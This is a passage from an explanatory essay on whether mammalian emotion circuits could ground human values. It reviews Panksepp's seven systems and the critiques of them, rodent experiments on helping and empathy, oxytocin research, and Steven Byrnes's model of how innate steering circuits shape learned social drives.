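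Kauvar and colleagues described the fading in mice with a simple equation. If x₀ is the level of the slow activity when a puff ends, its level t seconds later is

x(t) = x₀ × exp(−t/τ),

where τ sets how slowly it fades. The mice had 2.75 seconds between the end of one puff and the start of the next. If τ were 10 seconds, about 76% of the activity would remain when the next puff arrived, and the effect of the puffs would build up. If τ were one second, only about 6% would remain, and each puff would be almost a fresh start. The real recordings behaved in this general way. Changing τ alone accounted well for what ketamine did, while changing the strength of the puff's effect or the speed at which activity rose did not.

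Kauvar and colleagues kept only patients in whom ketamine had the expected effect on the eyelids, so the human recordings cannot be used to estimate how common that effect is. They were selective because some patients were taking an epilepsy drug that weakens ketamine, and others had barely closed their eyes in the first place or may have grown used to the puffs. The recordings do show what happened in the brain when the later eye closure shrank, and the match with mice is strikingly close.

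This is good evidence that humans and mice turn a brief unpleasant event into a lasting state by a similar process. It does not confirm Panksepp's seven systems, because Kauvar and colleagues studied only one unpleasant stimulus and did not compare, for example, fear with anger or grief. Panksepp might not have counted the discomfort of an air puff among the seven, since he classed sensory pleasures and displeasures separately. The slow activity was also not unique to emotion, since a neutral tone produced some of it in mice. That activity faded sooner, and ketamine shortened it too.

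The location of the slow activity doesn't fit Panksepp's account neatly either. In mice, deep regions mostly responded briefly, while the frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus stayed active for longer. The patterns that humans and mice shared most closely centred on three areas of cortex. When the team blocked the part of the thalamus that passes touch signals from the eye to the cortex, mice kept their reflex but showed less of the later eye closure. However, the team had few recordings from the human amygdala, and accepts that the amygdala may also be involved.

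These findings can be consistent with the experiments on rats without a cortex if deeper regions can start an emotional response and the cortex helps to sustain it. Panksepp suggested something similar to explain why the intense emotion that human patients feel when current reaches the periaqueductal gray fades soon after the current stops. He presumed that thought and memory were not keeping it going. He also required the arousal in any basic emotional system to outlast its trigger, but admitted that researchers had not studied this well with brain stimulation.

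### Whether rats feel what people feel

Panksepp's main evidence that animals have feelings is that they treat brain stimulation as good or bad. They learn to turn it on or off, and they return to places where they received one kind and avoid places where they received another, even without food or painful shocks. Rats also make their high-pitched play chirps when certain sites are stimulated, and they will stimulate themselves at every one of those sites if they can. Rewards and punishments usually work on people through how they feel, and Panksepp thought it would be strange if they worked on rats without any feeling at all.

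People can also describe what stimulation feels like. According to Panksepp, patients' descriptions broadly match the behaviour that stimulating the same regions causes in animals. Davis and Montag say, more cautiously, that comparable sites seem to produce comparable feelings. Surgeons put electrodes in people's brains for medical reasons, so researchers cannot map a person's emotions site by site as they can a rat's. Strong feelings can also arise from the cortex. Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe a case in which stimulating the human anterior cingulate caused a depressive despair that vanished when the current stopped.

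Illness and birth defects provide some further evidence. Davis and Montag cite observations of children born without a cerebral cortex, who smile and laugh when pleased and fuss, cry or arch their backs when displeased. These children cannot describe what they feel, so inferring their feelings involves much the same difficulty as inferring a rat's. The case of an adult known as Patient B is more informative. An infection had destroyed his amygdala, his insula, much of his anterior cingulate and several other areas that many neuroscientists consider essential to emotion. Yet his wife, the researchers and strangers who met him all found that he still had a full range of appropriate emotions. His case counts against some theories of where feelings arise, but because he still had part of his cortex, it does not show that deep regions produce feelings alone.

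The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that mammals share circuits for dealing with danger and other challenges, which he has called "survival circuits" since 2012, but he denies that we can infer from this what they feel. Paul and Mendl (2025) explain in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* that the term also covers circuits for feeding and reproduction, and that LeDoux uses it partly to avoid treating emotion as a single natural category. As Kret and colleagues describe his view, a survival circuit may be active during a conscious feeling of fear without either causing the other. On this view, feelings like ours may also require features found only in the human brain, and the only way to learn about a feeling is to ask whoever has it.

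Some human evidence supports LeDoux's separation of response from feeling. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls notes that damage to the amygdala can impair learned bodily responses to a threat while leaving the feeling of fear almost unchanged. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he concludes that a rat freezing at a sound it associates with a shock is a poor model of human emotion. The amygdala evidence shows that a researcher can measure a defensive response precisely and still be wrong about the feeling. It doesn't refute Panksepp, who thought the periaqueductal gray mattered more than the amygdala.

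Kret and colleagues reply to LeDoux with an argument from evolution. If a chimpanzee sees a snake, calls softly and backs away while watching it, the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes is that it is frightened, as a human would be. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, so if they behave alike for different reasons, something must have changed in one lineage or the other. Kret and colleagues would not say the same of a fruit fly. A scientist who always prefers the simplest mental process will assume that the chimpanzee feels nothing until somebody proves otherwise. Kret and colleagues recall that doctors once operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic because they assumed babies could not feel pain.

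This is a good argument against assuming that animals feel nothing, but it works best for chimpanzees, and Panksepp's experiments were mostly on rats. It is also more a reasonable starting assumption than a test. Kret and colleagues say that feelings in other animals remain mostly inaccessible to science, and Paul and Mendl point out that a brain could sort events into good and bad, and act accordingly, without feeling anything.

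Other mammals probably feel some things as pleasant and others as unpleasant, since they work hard to get the former and avoid the latter. We have much less reason to be confident that an enraged rat feels anything like human anger. This uncertainty may not matter much for grounding human values, because if the circuits steer what people pursue, they can shape human values whatever the rat feels.

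### Whether there are seven kinds

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged Panksepp's list in 2007, arguing that brain circuits do not correspond to categories such as anger and fear. *Bridging the Gap* (Mendl, Neville and Paul, 2022) describes Barrett's view that people construct an emotion when they use learned concepts to interpret sensations from their own bodies. On this view, the categories are human products that no animal could have inherited, but other species may well share "core affect", which varies only in how pleasant or unpleasant it is and how aroused the animal is.

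Some studies of people have found distinct patterns of behaviour, bodily change and brain activity for particular emotions. Others have found that these measures track pleasantness more reliably than they track any particular emotion. Languages also divide up feelings differently. Mendl and colleagues mention a Japanese word, *age-otori*, for looking worse after a haircut.

A defender of Panksepp can reply that he wrote the names in capitals because he did not equate the systems with the English words. He identified the systems by stimulating brains, and never expected to find them by sorting people's descriptions of their feelings. The two kinds of attack do come from stimulating different sites, and rats want the stimulation at one site but not the other. Davis and Montag add that rats can tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from that of the septal area, and the effects of morphine from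 those of cocaine. This suggests that the rats' states vary along more than a single scale from bad to good. But a rat may be able to tell two states apart even if they are not two emotions, just as a person can tell a headache from a toothache.

Barrett's objection therefore counts more against naming the circuits after human emotions than against the existence of the circuits. If Barrett is right, RAGE in a rat and anger in a person who has lost a promotion may share some wiring, but most of what makes the person's state anger comes from the person's concepts. Panksepp conceded something close to this about the higher levels of emotion. An AI system that treated RAGE as the essence of human anger would still be mistaken.

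Rolls objects to the list for a different reason. He thinks he can explain an enormous range of emotions without a few basic ones. He defines emotions as states produced by rewards (anything an animal will work for) and punishers (anything it will work to escape or avoid). Some rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes, gentle touch and pain, need no learning, and he thinks there may be about a hundred of these, each specified by different genes. The emotion depends on which reward or punisher is involved, how strong it is, and whether it arrives, fails to arrive or stops. For example, losing a reward makes people angry if they can do something about it and sad if they cannot, and escaping a punisher brings relief. Rolls gets the full range of emotions by combining these factors with what people learn and think.

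Rolls also thinks Panksepp built his theory on the wrong kind of behaviour. On this view, a fixed reaction such as flight needs no emotion to connect it to its trigger, and emotions are useful when an animal has to work out for itself how to get what it wants. Rolls argues that genes can do more by specifying goals than movements, because goals take less information to encode and leave the animal free to find new ways of reaching them.

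Panksepp's evidence is stronger than this criticism implies. A stimulated mouse that abandons its attack because the opponent is against a wall is not carrying out a rigid routine. Rats also work to start or stop stimulation, which makes it a reward or punisher by Rolls's own definition. The two theories might even describe the same circuits, with Panksepp starting from what the animal does and Rolls from what it is trying to obtain.

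They disagree more seriously about the cortex. Rolls locates the human experience of emotion mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the anterior cingulate, and reports that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impairs what people feel. Patient B is evidence against this view because he still felt emotion after losing part of his orbitofrontal cortex and much of his anterior cingulate, although he may have kept enough orbitofrontal cortex to do so. Rolls also considers the rat a much poorer guide than the macaque to how the human brain is organised. Most of Panksepp's own experiments were on rodents, so if Rolls is right about them, Panksepp's results are weaker evidence about human values than Sarma and Hay assume.

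Rolls's figure of a hundred is an estimate, so it is no better established than seven. Researchers can apply his definition to any animal that will work for something, which is why Paul and Mendl use a version of it. The definition lets them tell whether a state is good or bad for the animal and how strongly the animal cares, but not how many kinds of state there are.

The psychologist Paul Ekman's list of emotions, based on human facial expressions, included surprise, which is not one of Panksepp's seven, and had no equivalent of CARE or LUST. Panksepp's list also omits disgust, although humans show a characteristic gape when disgusted and rodents may do something similar. Rolls suspects that theorists may keep arriving at about seven categories because people can comfortably hold roughly that many in mind.

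The claim about a fixed list is the weakest of the three. Separate circuits for some kinds of behaviour almost certainly exist, but nobody has shown that there are seven, or that they correspond to seven kinds of feeling. Sarma and Hay could still use Panksepp's systems as examples of what mammals care about. If they used them as a complete specification, a machine might understand why a family grieves for its dog but not why the thought of eating it would disgust them.

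## Whether other mammals care for and help one another

Morality is largely about how people treat one another, so fear and appetite alone could not be its foundation. Panksepp's CARE and PANIC/GRIEF systems might provide the rest, but he described them mostly in parents, infants and close companions. If the mammalian view explains much of human morality, other mammals should also respond when an adult is in trouble. Researchers have tested this mainly on rats and mice.

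An animal may help because it is concerned for the other animal, because the other's distress upsets it, or because it wants company. These motives can all lead to the same behaviour, and most disagreement over the experiments is about which one caused it.

### Rats that free a trapped cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (*Helping a cagemate in need*, 2011) put a rat in an arena with a plastic tube whose door it could push aside. The tube held a trapped cagemate for 30 rats and was empty or held a toy rat for 40 others, some of which had a free cagemate behind a perforated screen. Each rat had one session a day for 12 days, with no training, and those that learned to open the door took about a week. By the end, 23 of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate were opening it regularly, compared with 5 of the 40 others. At first the rats froze when the door fell over. Later they opened it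 in one consistent way and showed no surprise, so they were probably doing it on purpose.

In a further test, the tube opened into a separate arena, so the freed cagemate could only go there. Nine rats that had learned to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate but stopped when the tube was empty. Another test added a second tube containing five chocolate chips. The rats opened both tubes equally quickly and left an average of 1.5 chips for the cagemate, although they could easily have eaten all five. Rats whose other tube was empty ate nearly all the chocolate.

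In 2014 the psychologist Alan Silberberg and his colleagues replied that the rats might simply want company. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* explains that they had found a weakness in the separate-arena test, because its rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought them company. When Silberberg's group tested inexperienced rats in the separate arena, the rats took longer to open the door and did not keep opening it. Experienced rats kept opening the door even when this freed nobody. Trapped rats also often went back into the tube after getting out, which is odd if the tube distressed them.

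Silberberg and others pursued that last point in a later paper, *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024). They photographed hamsters every ten seconds in a box with an open tube. In the first experiment, the hamsters were inside the tube in about 48 of 120 photographs, compared with about 10 expected by chance. After being locked in a tube during four sessions, rats still spent more time in and near it than chance would predict when it stayed open in the fifth. Both species dig burrows, so a tube may appeal to them. An animal might still like an open tube and dislike being shut in one, but we would expect rats that had been shut in to become warier of the tube.

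The desire for company doesn't explain everything, however. According to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, still opened a tube to get chocolate but did not open one to free a cagemate. The drug might also have made them less interested in company. The paper describes a second experiment that is harder to explain by a desire for company. Rats opened a door for a soaked rat in a pool of water but left it shut when the pool was dry, although the other rat would have been just as good company.

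More distress does not always bring more help. As evidence against empathy, Nugroho and colleagues cite a test in which the trapped rat struggled and urinated in a cylinder too small to turn around in. The free rats avoided the cylinder and never pressed the lever that would have opened it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had already suggested that an animal must control its own distress to help another, so they could say that the free rats were overwhelmed. That is possible, but a theory that fits both helping and avoidance must also predict which will happen.

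There is fairly good evidence that another rat's distress can prompt a rat to act, even if the rat is also seeking company. This does not show that the rat is concerned for the other. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude only that rats act to end distress, which may be the trapped rat's or their own.

### Rats that avoid hurting a neighbour

In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also gave an electric shock to a rat in the next compartment. On average, the 24 rats in the main test then pressed it less, though only nine clearly changed their choice.

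In a control group, the neighbours received the same sequences of shocks whatever the first rat pressed, and no rat clearly switched. This suggests that a rat has to learn that its own action causes a neighbour's pain before it will switch, and that hearing or smelling the neighbour in pain is not enough.

Rats still moved away from the harmful lever when it delivered two pellets and the harmless one delivered one, but not when the harmful lever delivered three. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues, in which rats chose between food with a shock to the neighbour and no food at all. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks than males in that version, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes.

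All 24 rats had earlier felt a few such shocks. In a group that had not, only 2 of 14 clearly switched. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues therefore think that the neighbour's squeals and movements may remind the rat of its own pain, and that the rat presses the other lever to feel better. They also found that a drug that silenced the anterior cingulate, which is involved in pain, weakened the avoidance.

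A selfish motive of this kind could still be an ancestor of the human rule against harming others. It would be much narrower than the rule, since it would protect only victims whose pain the animal can perceive. People also condemn harm to victims the offender never sees, as when a factory owner poisons a distant river and never meets anyone who drinks from it.

### How distress spreads

Emotional contagion occurs when one animal's emotion triggers a similar emotion in another. Caldarelli, Zucca and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks*, studied it in 32 mice by measuring their pupils. Each observer stood on a treadmill with its head held still while a second mouse nearby received tail shocks. The stronger the shock, the more the observer's pupils widened, although it did not run faster. A screen between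 the two mice reduced the response. When 18 mice watched films instead, an upright film of a shocked mouse had the most effect, the same film upside down had less, and a scrambled version had the least, so the observers were responding to the sight of a mouse and not just to flickering light.

Caldarelli and colleagues then mapped c-Fos, a protein that nerve cells produce after being active, across 169 brain regions in seven observers, seven shocked mice and six controls. The observers had more activity than the controls in 88 regions. The shocked mice had more activity than the controls in half of those regions and no others. In some regions, an observer's activity correlated with its partner's. Watching a shock therefore involves much of the same brain activity as receiving one, as well as activity in many other regions, and there is no single centre for empathy.

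The groups were small, and the map leaves out the cerebellum and the lower brainstem. Pupils also widen with any kind of arousal. As in the lever experiment, the observers had all been shocked before, so a mouse watching another get shocked may mostly fear that it will be next.

Caldarelli and colleagues mention reports of emotional contagion in birds, fish and even isopods, the crustacean group that includes woodlice. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of research on rescue behavior in ants, describes rats digging at and biting the tube around a trapped cagemate, strikingly like ants freeing a nestmate. Ants have no hypothalamus or cingulate cortex, so circuits shared by mammals cannot explain the resemblance. The helpfulness of rats and people might not be homologous either.

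### Mice that tend unconscious companions

Three research groups reported in early 2025 that mice respond vigorously to an unconscious mouse, even though it gives no sign of distress for them to catch. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, found that a mouse sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised partner, then bit its mouth and pulled on its tongue, and stopped once the partner began to move. Smithsonian Magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions* reports tongue-pulling in more than half of cases. When the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse removed it 80% of the time. Mice that received this treatment had clearer airways and woke sooner.

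*A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, by Sun, Wu and Hong in the same issue of *Science*, describes similar behaviour and reports that the medial amygdala detects whether another mouse is unresponsive. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), explains why pulling the tongue helps. Nerves from the tongue reach a part of the brainstem that controls waking. Pinching an anaesthetised mouse's tongue woke it sooner, while pinching its paw or back did not.

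The findings differ on some points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour towards dead mice, but Cao and colleagues saw it only towards living ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also saw more tongue-pulling between mice that knew each other. In Cao's experiments, males treated cagemates and strangers alike, while females did less for strangers.

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, offers a simpler explanation of Sun, Zhang and colleagues' results. The unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the "sleeping" mice that got little attention lay on their bellies. An open mouth in an unusual position may be enough to trigger ordinary grooming, which happens to clear the airway. Researchers could test this by laying unconscious mice on their bellies. However, Cao and colleagues found that mice use their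 jaw muscles harder when pulling a tongue than when grooming, so the two behaviours are at least physically different.

In OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025), the neuroscientist James Burkett argues that the mice's preference for familiar partners shows the behaviour is not a reflex, because the mouse takes account of who the other mouse is. But a familiar smell could also strengthen an automatic response. Two of the researchers behind the trapped-rat experiment now disagree about how to interpret the mice's behaviour. In Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal sees evidence of an ancient, automatic tendency to help, while Peggy Mason thinks the mice are disturbed and curious, and are investigating.

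Mason and Arakawa may be right about what the mice are trying to do, but if this behaviour regularly saves companions, natural selection could have favoured it without any mouse intending a rescue. The behaviour would then be a poor example of compassion, though compassion could still have evolved from it.

### Parental care and attacks on infants

Biologists have long suspected that helping adults grew out of caring for infants, and an experiment in mice now provides direct evidence. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes the experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, which examined the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus central to parental care. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced cells that had been active while a mouse was with pups,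 the mouse comforted adults less. Both kinds of care released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system.

The cells involved in the two behaviours overlap only partially, according to a Peking University abstract on the same research. Still, the silencing experiment is probably the best evidence so far that a mammal's concern for adults draws on the circuits for parenting.

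The same brain regions also contain cells that promote harm to infants. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes two groups of cells in male and female mice. One, in the medial preoptic area, promotes care. The other, in the connected bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, promotes attacks on pups. Each group suppresses the other, and an animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them.

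Fairly small changes can shift an animal between caring for infants and attacking them. Male mice that have never mated stop attacking pups and care for them after losing the organ that detects certain scents on contact. Weakly stimulating one set of cells in the medial amygdala makes males groom pups, while stimulating the same cells more strongly can make males kill them. Social conditions also matter. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* reports that male African striped mice became more caring if they lived alone after weaning, and killed more infants if they lived in crowded groups.

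Parental motivation can be very strong. Jamieson and Kohl cite work in which female rats pressed a lever more often for pups than for cocaine. But attacks on pups have their own neural circuits, so they are not simply a failure of care. If shared ancestry gives people a foundation for kindness to children, it may also give them one for cruelty.

### Oxytocin and bonding

The hypothalamus produces oxytocin, a hormone that makes the womb contract during childbirth and releases milk during nursing. It also acts in the brain, where it influences maternal behaviour and bonding. *Psychopathy to Altruism* (Sonne and Gash, 2018) reviews experiments in which people who inhaled oxytocin became less anxious and more trusting. It also made people conform more to their own group, which looks less like general kindness. As a treatment for the social difficulties of autism, it has produced modest benefits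 in some trials and none in others.

Much of oxytocin's reputation comes from studies of prairie voles, small North American rodents that usually form lasting pairs. When researchers used drugs to block the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which cells detect the hormone, voles did not develop the usual preference for their mates. The voles therefore seemed to need oxytocin to bond.

In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and their colleagues tested this by using gene editing to breed three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Males and females from these lines still preferred their mates to strangers of the opposite sex. Mothers gave birth to living pups, and parents raised them to weaning.

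Oxytocin may still contribute to bonding in ordinary voles. An animal that has never had the receptor might develop another way to bond, whereas a drug suddenly blocks the receptor in an adult brain that has come to rely on it. Some of the drugs may also have affected other receptors. But the result shows that voles can form pairs without oxytocin signalling through this receptor, so oxytocin cannot be the one chemical that attachment requires.

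Chemicals other than oxytocin also matter. Sonne and Gash report that pair bonding in prairie voles also depends on receptors for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* that vasopressin acting in the amygdala led mice to groom cagemates in pain and lick their injuries. Opioids matter too, as Panksepp's work on puppies suggested. Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe infant guinea pigs whose distress calls fell to about 6% of their usual rate after a low dose of morphine and rose by 52% after a drug that blocks opioids. Yet the tongue-pulling that Sun, Zhang and colleagues saw did require oxytocin. The chemical an animal needs seems to depend on the behaviour, and perhaps on how its brain developed.

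Mammals could still share a tendency to form bonds, because several chemicals could support it. But a shared chemical is weaker evidence of shared behavior or motives than people often assume. The presence of oxytocin in both people and voles doesn't by itself show that it does the same job in both, or that people love for the same reasons voles do.

### Who gets help

Whether a rat frees a trapped rat depends partly on which strains it has lived with. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, a follow-up to the trapped-cagemate experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal's group found that rats freed cagemates and strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of a different strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain later helped rats of that strain but not of their own.

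The preference therefore comes from experience, not from recognising genetic relatives. Rats learn to help the kinds of rat they grow up with. The preference can broaden, since a single companion was enough to make a rat help others of that companion's strain. But a rat may also ignore a trapped animal simply because it looks or smells unfamiliar. The rats in the lever experiment did avoid shocking strangers, so the bias may be weaker when a rat would cause the harm itself.

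People have similar biases. Like rats, they respond to others' distress, become attached to particular companions and help some individuals more readily than others. But people also sometimes judge these tendencies unfair. A doctor in an emergency ward may feel more for a neighbour than for a foreigner and still believe that the sicker patient should be treated first. None of the experiments on rats and mice shows an animal applying a rule against its own preferences in this way. They also don't show that an animal recognises a duty to a stranger, since a rat that frees one may only be doing what it wants to do.

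Blame is another important part of human morality. A person who sees one stranger rob another may be angry on the victim's behalf and want the thief punished. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* proposes a counterpart in rats. The word "like" in its title is appropriate, because animals may turn on an aggressor out of fear or because fighting excites them. To show blame, an experiment would have to find that bystanders respond differently to the same injury depending on whether the animal that caused it was attacking or defending itself.

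## The view that evolution supplies reward signals and learning supplies values

A rat that frees its cagemate can see, hear and smell the trapped animal. People can react to written words alone. A woman who reads in a text message that someone insulted her friend at a meeting may be upset within a second. No gene could have specified her friend, the meeting or the English language, so she must have learned what the message means. Yet her reaction is as automatic as a flinch. Panksepp said that learning changes what sets off an instinct, but this alone doesn't explain how the brain connects an inherited circuit to a thought that none of her ancestors ever had.

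Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has been thinking about this problem since 2019. He posted an answer online in 2024 and released the latest paper version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in May 2026. He hopes engineers could eventually use this knowledge to build AI systems that care about people, but the theory is about human brains.

### Learning and steering

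In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes specify its learning methods and general layout, but it starts life without knowledge, and its first outputs are random. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits carry out particular tasks that the animal never has to learn.

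Byrnes compares these circuits to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that handles specific real-world rules, such as the code in tax software that attaches an extra form for customers in Texas. For example, when an animal is undernourished, one group of cells in the hypothalamus produces hunger, sends the cortex reward signals for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

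Byrnes uses "innate drive" to mean a steering circuit that sends reward or punishment to the Learning Subsystem. Together, the innate drives make up the brain's reward function. The same program can master chess or Go, depending on what its designers reward. Similarly, a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human cortex learns to win respect, largely because their steering circuits reward different things. This division between steering and learning resembles the triune brain theory, but Byrnes rejects that theory's account of how the brain evolved.

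Each part needs its own way of sensing the world. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is usually a bird. Genes can't attach this reaction to cells in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns visual patterns from experience, and which cells will represent a dark shape isn't fixed in advance. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, has fixed wiring and can trigger the escape. But it can detect only simple things such as blobs and kinds of movement, and no fixed detector of this sort could recognise a debt, an exam grade or an insult.

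### How a fixed circuit could respond to an insult

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later chapter of the series, gives an example in which an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. His understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in his cortex. Genes can't have wired that pattern to a social instinct, because the pattern depends on what he has learned about Rita, politics and grammar. Saying that his brain learned the connection isn't enough either, because a learning process needs a signal to correct its errors. Byrnes admits that a critic could conclude that the problem has no solution and that the cortex must start out with more content than he believes. He instead proposes four mechanisms that work together, and he explains most of them using the example of a spider.

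The first is an innate detector in the brainstem, which responds to scuttling movements and makes the person jittery. It is crude, so a centipede can set it off and a venomous spider that sits still may not.

People also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small groups of cells, mostly in the amygdala and striatum, that learn to anticipate a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem. A standard learning rule shows the principle. Let c be 1 when the person is thinking of a spider and 0 otherwise, and let w be the strength of the link between that thought and the predictor. The predictor's output is p = w × c. If s is the reaction that actually occurs, the link changes by

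Δw = η × (s − p) × c,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that w starts at 0, the reaction has a strength of 1, and η is 0.2. The first spider raises w to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36, and after ten spiders it is about 0.89. By then the thought of a spider produces almost the full reaction, because the Steering Subsystem can act on the prediction as if the detector had fired. Genes never had to locate the concept of a spider in the cortex. They only had to determine which reaction trains the predictor and where its output goes.

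This rule would make mistakes without some control over attention. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brain might link the singer to the jitters. Byrnes suggests that the detector also forces attention onto what the person sees, which ends the daydream. He thinks the learning rate drops to or near zero whenever a person is attending to memory or imagination. The predictor then learns to link the jitters to spiders, cobwebs and a certain corner of the basement instead of the singer.

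In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes adds that predictions must be able to produce real reward and punishment. If a spider were unpleasant only when seen, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn that unseen spiders don't matter. Because the thought of a nearby spider is also unpleasant, the person has a lasting reason to leave the room.

The last mechanism responds to what other people feel. Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking all turn on one signal, which indicates that the person is thinking of another human being. Predictors can also turn it on when the other human is absent. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body's sensations, so the parts of the cortex that represent feelings can settle on whatever feeling best fits the other person. A predictor that learned what stress is like from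 a person's own life then responds to someone else's stress. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second, and may lead to kindness or cruelty.

He gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One of the employee's predictors, trained on what he sees, has learned that talking to Zoe usually stresses him. Another, trained on his inner sensations, responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. The Steering Subsystem can therefore receive both pieces of information without confusing them.

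This view may explain how the words of the text message upset the woman. The message makes her think of her friend, her cortex supplies the feeling of humiliation, and a predictor passes on a signal of displeasure that her steering circuits can use without any information about meetings or English.

On this account, social instincts can respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. Byrnes thinks this matches everyday experience. But suppose the friend never learns of the insult and so feels nothing. The woman might still be upset because she imagines how he would feel if he knew, which the theory allows. She might also think the insult was wrong whether or not he would have minded, and it is less clear how the theory explains that judgment.

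### Compassion, spite and the wish to be admired

Byrnes uses these mechanisms to build what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. It responds to another person's apparent pleasure or displeasure, and the effect depends on whether the brain currently treats that person as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes adds physiological arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. In simplified form,

r = a × f × u,

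where r is the reward, a is arousal, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and u is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem displeased. Take a to be 0.5. If a friend is suffering, with f = 1 and u = −1, the reward is −0.5, so the sight is unpleasant and there is a motive to help. If an enemy is suffering, f is −1 and the reward is +0.5, which we would call schadenfreude. A person may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's feelings, because a is higher. Byrnes thinks the real relationship is more complicated than multiplication, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

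He says less about how the brain decides who is a friend. People may come to seem friendlier if good things happen around them, as when someone shares food with a hungry person, but he expects many other innate circuits to contribute.

The same circuit could make people want admiration, without a separate circuit for it. Eye contact strongly activates the signal for thinking of another person. When Zoe looks a man in the eye, she is nearly always thinking about him too, so his circuit is most sensitive to her feelings when they are likely to be about him. Over time, he learns to want Zoe to feel good about him in particular. Someone who walks up and says "hey" has the same effect.

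In "Social drives 1", Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| The other person is | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

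Byrnes once thought that people most want admiration from those they admire. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for approval often differ in strength within the same person, which might seem surprising if one circuit produces both. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the corner of her eye or to distant voices, but does react when someone looks straight at her. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to want approval more than she learns compassion. Someone who reacts to every passer-by might learn more compassion than desire for approval.

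Sympathy Reward can also lead people to ignore suffering. Because a friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, a person can get relief by helping or by looking away. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not really a person, or actually doing fine. Byrnes suspects that people don't always do this partly because Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine others admiring their compassion. He thinks both rewards also influence moral reasoning by making some principles seem appealing and others repugnant. If so, a principle such as preventing all suffering would get its appeal from a circuit that often doesn't respond to strangers' suffering and can make an enemy's pain pleasant to think about.

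Byrnes isn't sure how much of this applies to other mammals. The experiments in which rats freed trapped companions are consistent with a compassion circuit, but he points out that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. When he wrote, he had found no evidence on whether rats go out of their way to spite a rat they hate.

### How much of the account to believe

Byrnes's confidence falls as the theory becomes more specific. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he says the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems are "rock-solid" in his mind. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning rate and, to a lesser extent, about the brief empathetic simulations. The compassion/spite circuit and the other examples are much more speculative, and he calls them "oversimplified at best".

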